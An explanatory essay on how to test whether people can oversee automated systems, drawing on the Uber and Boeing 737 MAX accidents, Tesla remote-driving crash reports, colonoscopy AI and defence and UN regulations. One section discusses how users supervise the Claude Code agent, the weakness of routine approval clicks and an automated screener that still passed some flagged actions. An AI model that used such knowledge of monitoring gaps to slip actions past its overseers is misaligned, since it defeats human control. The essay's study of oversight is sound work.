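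Uber had removed other protections. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events. After that, one person did both jobs. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

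### The alarms Boeing left out

Uber relied on an attentive person to step in, and Boeing similarly relied on pilots when it designed the 737 MAX. Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator that left out most of what crews later faced.

The aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. One faulty sensor was enough to trigger it. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

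According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing tested an unwanted activation of MCAS by moving the simulated tail as MCAS would have. Pilots saw a wheel turn beside them, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. Boeing assumed, as guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed, that pilots would readily recognise the problem and act at once. It rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

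In real flight, the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings differed. Boeing had simulated the effect of MCAS on the aircraft but not the sensor fault, so the test pilots didn't have to make sense of these other warnings at the same time.

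Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Its crew seem to have used the switches that cut power to the tail's motor, as the procedure requires, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the column. The recorder shows tail movements shortly before the crash that were possible only with the power back on.

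On the flight just before the Lion Air accident, a different crew faced the same sensor fault in the same aircraft and landed safely. After several unwanted movements, the captain cut power to the stabilizer trim, switched it on again, saw the problem return, and cut it for good. This crew also had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, which the accident crew did not. Their response happened to be good enough, but the safe landing does not prove that pilots respond as Boeing expected. The captain did not act at once, and the NTSB found that the responses on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions.

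The Board made seven recommendations to the FAA. Two were to require Boeing and other manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to change designs, procedures or training where pilots may not react as assumed. A third was to tell foreign regulators about these. Two more were to establish proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots and to require manufacturers to use them. The last two concerned cockpit tools that show crews what to do first when they face many alerts.

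The report is based on preliminary information and, as the Board's chairman stressed, does not analyse the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. It shows that the simulator test was incomplete. We can't learn from it how many of Boeing's test pilots would have struggled with the full set of alarms, because nobody had tested them with it.

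### What the rules now require

In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to update its requirements on cockpit design and human factors, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains. Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, the maker of a new airliner must show that its assumptions about how long pilots take to respond are realistic, based on test data or other technical validation and on expert consensus. This section takes effect only after the FAA has issued further regulations. A neighbouring section requires alerting systems that help crews decide what to do first. In 2022 Congress exempted the last two versions of the MAX from that requirement, on condition that Boeing add other safeguards.

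The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since September 2024, requires aircraft systems to give crews the information they need to correct an unsafe condition in time. The rule deals mainly with hidden equipment faults, and none of the four NTSB recommendations it claims to address comes from the MAX report. Changes in the FAA's practice come closer to what the NTSB wanted. The agency says in *Certification Reform Efforts* that it now examines manufacturers' assumptions about response times more thoroughly, and that airline pilots with varied experience now take part in the evaluations that determine training.

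A manufacturer still can't look up a realistic pilot response time. In *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a literature review for the FAA, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) warn that the more specific a response time is, the less it applies elsewhere. HSToday reported that the Transportation Department's Inspector General found the FAA lacked quantified data on how pilots react. So a manufacturer has to measure pilots' responses in its own cockpit, starting from the fault and letting every alert go off.

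### Knowing how it ended

People who read about these accidents already know the outcome, which makes the right action look more obvious than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57 per cent. In a second experiment, he told people the result and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, but it still influenced their answers.

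Experts reviewing cases in their own field can also be influenced by the outcome. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care given in a set of real cases. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other, and each reviewer saw only one version. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

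Hindsight bias casts little doubt on the Tempe gaze data, which would be worrying even if nobody had crossed the road. It matters more for judgements, such as whether a manager should have foreseen the danger of putting one operator in the car, or whether a crew should have picked the right checklist out of three. An organisation can reduce the bias by showing experienced operators the recording only up to the moment of decision, asking what they would do next, and mixing the case with others that ended harmlessly. Few do this, perhaps because it takes many people's time to review an event whose lesson already seems clear.

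### Reports that people choose to make

Most failures hurt nobody, and no board investigates them, but aviation workers report many of them voluntarily. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. In these reports, people describe in their own words how they misread a display or lost track of an autopilot mode. The reports show that a problem can happen, but not how often, because their number depends on who chooses to file one.

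This makes trends hard to spot, as a similar scheme for air traffic controllers shows. A Senate Commerce Committee document described the scheme as potentially valuable and listed an accurate count of controllers' errors among the FAA's top priorities. Recorded errors rose by 53 per cent between 2009 and 2010, while the scheme was spreading, and the FAA attributed the rise to better reporting. But the Inspector General found that errors had risen by 39 per cent at the control centres where computers had been detecting them automatically for years, so better reporting was probably not the whole explanation.

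### Three crashes under remote control

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles in the United States. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), an NHTSA presentation, examines crashes in which the automated system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. This would exclude a crash that happened after a remote driver had been steering for a full minute with the automation off. Espeland describes the figures as purely descriptive and makes no claims about safety.

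The reports include some of the first public evidence about remote driving. In July 2025, a safety monitor in a Tesla in Austin asked for help. A remote operator took control, sped up to 8 mph, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator drove a Tesla into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor at the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. A later report, from Houston, was the first in which Tesla recorded the driver as remote. ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report* counts the Houston collision, a minor bump, as the third under remote control among 22 Tesla reports, and calls the pattern potentially problematic.

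The crash rate for remote driving depends on how often remote operators take the wheel, and Tesla was one of the companies that would not tell Senator Markey's office how often its remote staff step in. Three out of 22 crashes seems like a lot for something that presumably accounts for very little of the driving. Three crashes in 300 attempts would be a rate of one in 100, which would be alarming for such slow manoeuvres, but the rate would be one in 10,000 if operators had taken the wheel 30,000 times.

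Without that denominator, even a comparison between companies can mislead. Suppose one company has three crashes in 3,000 remote drives and another has six in 30,000. The second has twice as many crashes, but its rate is one-fifth as high. Even with the denominator, three crashes are too few to give a precise rate. Three in 3,000 drives is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 340 to one in 4,800. It would also be unfair to compare remote drivers with the software mile for mile, because remote drivers take over when the car is already stuck somewhere awkward.

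The crash descriptions are useful even without a crash rate. In two of the three crashes, someone in the car had asked for help beforehand, so a designer can ask what the remote driver saw of the kerb and why the person in the car did not stop it in time. Electrek (2026) reported that a Tesla in Dallas hit a metal chain while turning into a car park, as one in Austin had done eight months earlier.

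For about a year, nobody outside Tesla and the regulator could make such connections, because Tesla redacted the description of every crash as confidential business information. It was the only operator to do so, while Waymo, Zoox and others filed detailed accounts. Tesla later released 17 of the descriptions, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reported that most of those crashes were not the automated system's fault. The redactions had hidden evidence in Tesla's favour as well as the remote drivers' mistakes.

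Companies also choose which statistics to publish. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of serious statistical problems in Tesla's safety data and quoted former employees who had labelled videos from its cars. They described seeing many clips of Teslas making serious mistakes, such as hitting a concrete wall, driving into roadworks, not making way for emergency vehicles and narrowly missing children. Their accounts are worth investigating, but they also lack a denominator, and the clips the employees were given to label may not have shown typical trips.

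### Counting disengagements

For years, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements, the times when the system failed or the test driver took over for safety. Newspapers used the figures to rank the companies. In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu ranked first, with six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo had 110 in about 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,200. A year earlier, Baidu had reported one around every 206 miles.

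Six events are too few for such a ranking, because chance alone could produce that count if the true rate were anywhere from one in 8,300 miles to one in 49,000. The companies also drove on different roads and had to judge for themselves which takeovers counted. A company that tells its drivers to step in at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that lets them wait, although its tests are probably safer.

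For studying operators, the bigger fault is that the count leaves out the occasions when a driver should have taken over and didn't. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the car warned that its automated system was switching off. The operator took control within three seconds and correctly logged the event. A disengagement report for that trip would have shown one prompt takeover, but not whether the operator watched the road, as the job required, during the 19 minutes that followed.

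### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Software agents leave far more complete logs than cars do. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It has traditionally asked the user for approval before each significant action, unless the user turned these requests off.

Anthropic studied how people supervise its AI agent. New users let it run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, The Decoder reports. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 per cent, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between two user messages), compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Perhaps people stop checking every step as they gain experience and watch for trouble instead, which would be a sensible way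 to supervise. But people who had bad experiences may have given up before their 750th session, and those who remain may set harder tasks that need more correction. Separating these explanations would require following the same people over time on similar work.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of the requests they are shown, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. The approval rate alone can't show whether it has. If 20 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and users reject 30, the rate is 97 per cent whether those 30 include all of the dangerous requests or none of them. Someone has to establish independently which requests were dangerous, as testers do when they plant faults.

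Anthropic used the figure to support a change to its product, auto mode, in which software screens the agent's actions in place of the user. The company says this matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. It may well be right, since a person who clicks "yes" hundreds of times a day is a weak safeguard. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that approval fatigue is real, but points out that auto mode would still have let the action through in 11 per cent of the cases examined. Anthropic chose the measures, holds the logs and gains from agents that work longer without stopping. Its results would be more credible if outside researchers could draw their own sample of requests.

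### Skills that fade over months

Despite these faults, records from real work can show changes that happen too slowly to appear in any simulator session. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people who hand a task to a machine lose the skill to do it themselves. To test this claim, researchers need to follow people through months of ordinary use and then a period without the machine.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish clinics introduced an AI system. The system marks possible growths on the video while a doctor examines the bowel. After its introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations.

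Before doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The confidence interval for this drop of six percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The drop remained when the researchers allowed for differences such as patients' age and sex.

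It is less certain whether the doctors had lost skill. The clinics did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. Or they may have come to expect the AI's markings and looked less carefully on days without them. That would be just as bad for patients, but a reminder might fix it, while regaining lost skill would take practice.

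The examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, also less than they had found unaided before. If doctors had only become worse at working without help, the aided examinations should have matched or beaten the old rate. Either something else had changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients, or the doctors' habits had declined in ways the AI could not make up for. The AI can only mark what the camera shows, and the doctor still has to steer the camera into every fold.

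A stronger study would introduce the AI to clinics at different times, in random order, so that researchers could use the clinics still without it to detect any general change in patients or workload. It would also have each doctor work unaided at regular intervals for a year or more. A remote-driving company could similarly have its staff drive a set course by hand every month and keep all the results, both good and bad.

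## How are the methods combined to support a decision?

Suppose a company wants one remote operator to supervise three delivery vehicles. No single method can show that this is safe, and the company can't afford to use every method on every question. It can use the cheaper methods first to find out what might go wrong, and reserve operators' time and road trials for questions it can't answer any other way.

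### A workable order

The company starts by reviewing accident reports and its own logs to learn how similar operations have failed. It also runs a tabletop exercise to find where its plans clash with those of the fire service or the police. It uses the results of both to list hazards. If a hazard leaves one second to respond and the data link alone can take up a third of that second, there is no point in testing operators on it. The engineers have to make the vehicle respond by itself or keep it off the roads where the hazard occurs.

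A structured hazard analysis can identify failures that have never happened. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. For each command, they ask what would happen if it never came, came when it shouldn't, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or ended too soon. For example, an operator's stop command is dangerous if it comes too late or if it halts the vehicle on a level crossing.

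The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a team that applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the mandatory safety processes were complete, the team found another 50 safety-critical issues, including ambiguous handovers between person and machine. These findings led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. STPA gives no probabilities and its results depend on who does the analysis, so the count shows that the earlier processes missed a lot but doesn't measure how dangerous the aircraft was.

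Computer models then narrow the choice. With the times in the earlier queueing example, an operator with three vehicles is busy 47 per cent of the time, and 4 per cent of requests wait more than five minutes. That is good enough to continue only if a vehicle can safely stand still for five minutes. Otherwise, the company has to change the vehicle or the staffing before recruiting anyone for a simulator test.

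Full human-in-the-loop tests come next, although small formative tests can start in the first week. Testers plant failures from the hazard list, including one late in a quiet shift. If operators miss more failures than the limit the company set beforehand, the designers fix the system and new participants take the next test. If operators fail in a way nobody had listed, the company should go back to the hazard analysis, because other hazards are probably missing too.

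Rehearsals and field trials add shift changes, weather and bad connections. If something unexpected happens at this stage, the company should usually return to the simulator. For example, if the video freezes for eight seconds on the road and the operator misjudges where the vehicle is, the company has seen this happen only once, but it can repeat the freeze with thirty operators in a simulator.

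The company can then release the system in stages, starting with one vehicle per operator. The Department of Defense similarly recommends certifying military systems for a few tasks at first and for more as they mature. Before each stage, the company should write down which result would make it return to the previous one, such as two missed faults in a month. After launch, it will have a motive to explain each miss away, because going back would disappoint customers.

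### How European air traffic control matches methods to maturity

European air traffic researchers have long matched their methods to how developed an idea is. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, developed the European Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM) with several research partners (*What is E-OCVM*, 2007). According to ATC Network's *ATC Special Bulletin Series* (2022), projects at the time often worked in isolation, set objectives and recorded results inconsistently, and gave decision-makers no clear information.

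The method concentrates on three phases: defining the scope of an idea (V1), finding out whether it is feasible (V2), and developing and integrating it until industry could start building it (V3). Expert workshops suit V1, while computer models and early prototypes suit V2. By V3, researchers need realistic simulations with working controllers, and often shadow or live trials. Stakeholders decide on the idea's progress based on its maturity, according to a project description on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database.

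For example, a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft might let one controller handle a larger area. If ten controllers cope well with a rough prototype in V2, the project has a reason to build a better prototype, but not yet to give any controller a larger area. Even a good result in V3 comes before the finished product exists.

In *The "European" Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM)*, Eurocontrol staff Borkenhagen, Makins and Valmorisco (2006) called E-OCVM a "standard" for all European air traffic research. They were describing their own agency's product, and wide use doesn't prove that it leads to better decisions. ATC Network considers the fundamentals sound but notes that the method was last updated in 2010, before researchers began using AI to divide work differently between controllers and machines. A later research call on CORDIS covers less invasive ways to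 measure controllers' performance, including eye tracking and speech recognition.

### An assurance case for three vehicles

An assurance case connects the results of different methods to the decision. It has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom, and an argument in between for why the evidence supports the claim. The Department of Defense advises developers to divide the main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test. They should also record "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false.

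"One operator can safely supervise three vehicles" is too vague to test. A better claim names the town, the weather, the software version, the length of the shift and the operator's training. NuScale's approval for three operators was similarly tied to a reactor that needs no quick human action. The evidence in this example is invented:

| What has to be true | Evidence | Method | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
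| A vehicle that needs help can wait safely. | It stopped in a safe place in 300 of 300 staged failures. | Track and road tests | The staged failures may be too simple. |
| Requests rarely pile up. | The model predicts that 4% wait over five minutes, and pilot logs agree. | Queueing model and field trial | A flooded road could stop all three vehicles at once. |
| The operator notices a fault that the vehicle doesn't report. **(Weakest link)** | All 30 operators caught one unannounced fault late in a quiet shift. | Human-in-the-loop test | Up to 10% of operators might miss it. |
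| Other people can do their part. | A tabletop exposed a missing phone number, and a night-time drill confirmed the repair. | Tabletop and rehearsal | Staff change and forget. |
| The company will notice if performance declines. | A monitoring plan with limits set in advance. | Event review and planted faults | It is only a plan until the service starts. |

Whether operators catch enough of the faults that the vehicle fails to report depends on how often those faults occur. If observers rode in the vehicles for 60,000 hours and never saw one, the 95 per cent upper limit on the fault rate would be one in 20,000 hours. If operators miss at most one in ten, also at 95 per cent confidence, a missed fault happens no more than once in 200,000 vehicle hours. Confidence in this combined limit is only about 90 per cent, because each of the two limits has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

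The calculation also assumes that faults and misses are unrelated, but heavy rain could confuse the vehicle's sensors and blur the operator's video at the same time. If operators then missed half the faults, the limit would be one missed fault in 40,000 hours. Although the claim is about the operator, most of the reassurance in this case comes from the vehicle's low failure rate. If the vehicle failed silently once every 100 hours, the same thirty successful operators would support a limit of one missed fault in 1,000 hours, which no regulator should accept.

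An assurance case can make thin evidence look thorough, because its diagram shows weak and strong evidence in boxes of the same size. The Department of Defense acknowledges that it is hard to work out how much confidence a whole case deserves. The company that writes the case also wants it to succeed. It helps to hire someone to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, starting with branches that depend on the same simulator, since one unrealistic feature could undermine them all. One branch without adequate evidence can be enough for a refusal, as in EASA's finding on single-pilot cruising.

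### What the US military asks for

Singh and Szajnfarber observe in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (2025) that testing has focused on how well the equipment performs rather than how it works with its operators. Recent American defence guidance tries to correct this.

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook matches the test to the person's role. When a person must approve the machine's recommendation, testers examine whether the screen presents it well enough for an informed decision. When a person monitors the machine and can intervene, they test whether the machine detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds effectively. When the machine runs unsupervised, they test whether it stays reliable and within the limits of what its commander intended. Testers also have to cover the transitions between these arrangements, including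 cases where the machine relies on a person to step in and nobody does.

The guidebook says the department's models and measures for teams of people and machines "are not yet comprehensive or mature". It says that surveys of users' opinions are not enough, and that reaction time and accuracy may miss important parts of teamwork. It does recommend standardised measures of awareness, and says a future edition will include tools for human performance standards. For now, testers have a good list of questions but few agreed pass marks. The department's companion guide, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), urges developers to test calibrated trust early to avoid costly rework.

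The guidebook is advice, but the Department of Defense's testers must follow *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). They must evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, even outside its expected limits, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. Each programme's test plan must include a strategy for evaluating people and machines together, but testers define how much testing is enough. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it does not yet cover a commander directing drones through a language model.

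### What regulators adopted in 2026

A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers have to show that their driving systems pose no unreasonable risk. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) indicate that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A parallel technical regulation calls for evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

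This approach lets manufacturers choose suitable methods, but the first version gives regulators little help in deciding on remote staffing. According to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. The proposal is to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention separately. A list of topics for future work, also published by GlobalAutoRegs, includes remote assistance among the matters the original rules don't address. A company that wants one operator for three vehicles will therefore have to look to national rules or justify the arrangement itself.

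The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code applies to cargo ships from 1 July 2026 but is voluntary, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* gives 1 January 2032 as the expected date for a mandatory version.

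The code is clearer about what the crew must be able to do. Crew members who manage an autonomous ship, on board or ashore, should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it, verify its decisions and override it, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026). Infomarine reports that national authorities may consider existing standards of training and watchkeeping for staff in remote centres. But a training certificate doesn't show that someone can override a ship in time while watching two others. The period when the code is voluntary would be a good time to collect evidence of that ability, if authorities ask for it.

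### When the methods disagree

In a hypothetical simulator test, 20 operators each supervise three vehicles. Their average workload is a comfortable 25 out of 100, but six fail to notice a vehicle stopped on tram tracks.

The company should not approve the arrangement. The claim was that operators would catch such faults, but plausibly 12 to 54 per cent of them would miss this one. Low workload ratings can't offset that, because they measure how the shift felt. Averaging all the results into one score would be worse still, because the twenty operators' low workload ratings would obscure the fact that six of them missed the fault.

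Next the testers find out why the six missed it. They first check the simulator's log, because an operator can't respond to a warning that never appeared. Say it appeared for all six. Eye-tracking recordings show that four never looked at it, and the other two explain in interviews that they took it for a routine stop. The first problem calls for a more noticeable alert and the second for a clearer message.

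The workload ratings are still useful for choosing the repair. These operators weren't overloaded, so if each had two vehicles instead of three, they would have even less to do and might pay less attention. If they had rated their workload at 80, fewer vehicles would have been the obvious thing to try.

The results can also conflict the other way, when workload is high but operators miss no faults. They may have had no spare capacity. Before approval, the testers could add a second fault during the first, or run the same scenario at the end of a full shift. If performance drops sharply, the company has found the operators' limit. Shorter shifts may be enough to manage the strain if performance holds.

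Simulator and field trial results may disagree. Six missed faults in the simulator still matter after a month on the road without one, because perhaps no vehicle stopped on the tracks that month. But if two faults are missed on the road, they count for more than a perfect simulator result, since they show that the problem occurs in real work.

### When an update makes the evidence stale

Most assurance cases describe a system that will soon change. The Department of Defense's manual requires programme managers to set criteria for further testing after a system enters service, and to monitor changes in its design or surroundings. The department's guidebook recommends separating critical software from the rest, so that minor changes need less testing. This saves a lot of work, but a change that is minor for the vehicle, such as a new colour for the "vehicle stopped" icon, can be important for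 the operator. The guidebook's examples of critical software are flight controls and the modules that check users' identity and permissions, so a careless reader would class the icon change as minor.

Even a clear improvement to an autonomous system can invalidate earlier evidence about the people who work with it. Suppose an update lets delivery vehicles handle the easy problems themselves. Each vehicle now asks for help every 20 minutes instead of every 10, but the remaining requests are harder and take 4 minutes instead of 2. In the queueing model, the operator is still busy 47 per cent of the time, so a company that tracked only how busy its operators were would see no change. But the average wait doubles from 45 to 90 seconds, and the share of requests that wait more than five minutes rises from 4 to 11 per cent.

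The update may also change what operators expect. If vehicles used to stop for every plastic bag and now drive past them, operators have to learn which stops still matter. Those trained on the old version may trust the vehicles too little at first and too much a few months later, so a single test on the day of the update would miss the later problem.

The assurance case helps the company decide which tests to repeat after a change, because each piece of evidence belongs to a branch. If engineers fix a memory fault and the fix doesn't affect what the operator sees or does, the company can test the vehicle and check that requests look the same as before. If an update changes how often requests come or how long they take, the company should run the model again and compare its predictions with the first weeks of logs. New alerts, a new way to hand over control or a new division of authority call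 for another human-in-the-loop test with planted faults.

The Department of Defense wants automated software tests to run with every update, and a computer can repeat them overnight. Tests with operators are harder to repeat because the same fault can't surprise someone twice. A company that updates its software every two weeks and needs 30 new operators for each test would need 780 a year. It makes more sense to group the changes that affect operators into two or three releases a year, test those properly, and release other fixes in between.

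The company also needs a way to reverse the change. In its manual, the Department of Defense tells test organisations to support systems that can return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear. This restores the software to a known state, but the operators may have spent three months learning that the vehicle handles blocked lanes by itself. Right after the reversal, the vehicle will wait for them to notice that a lane is blocked.
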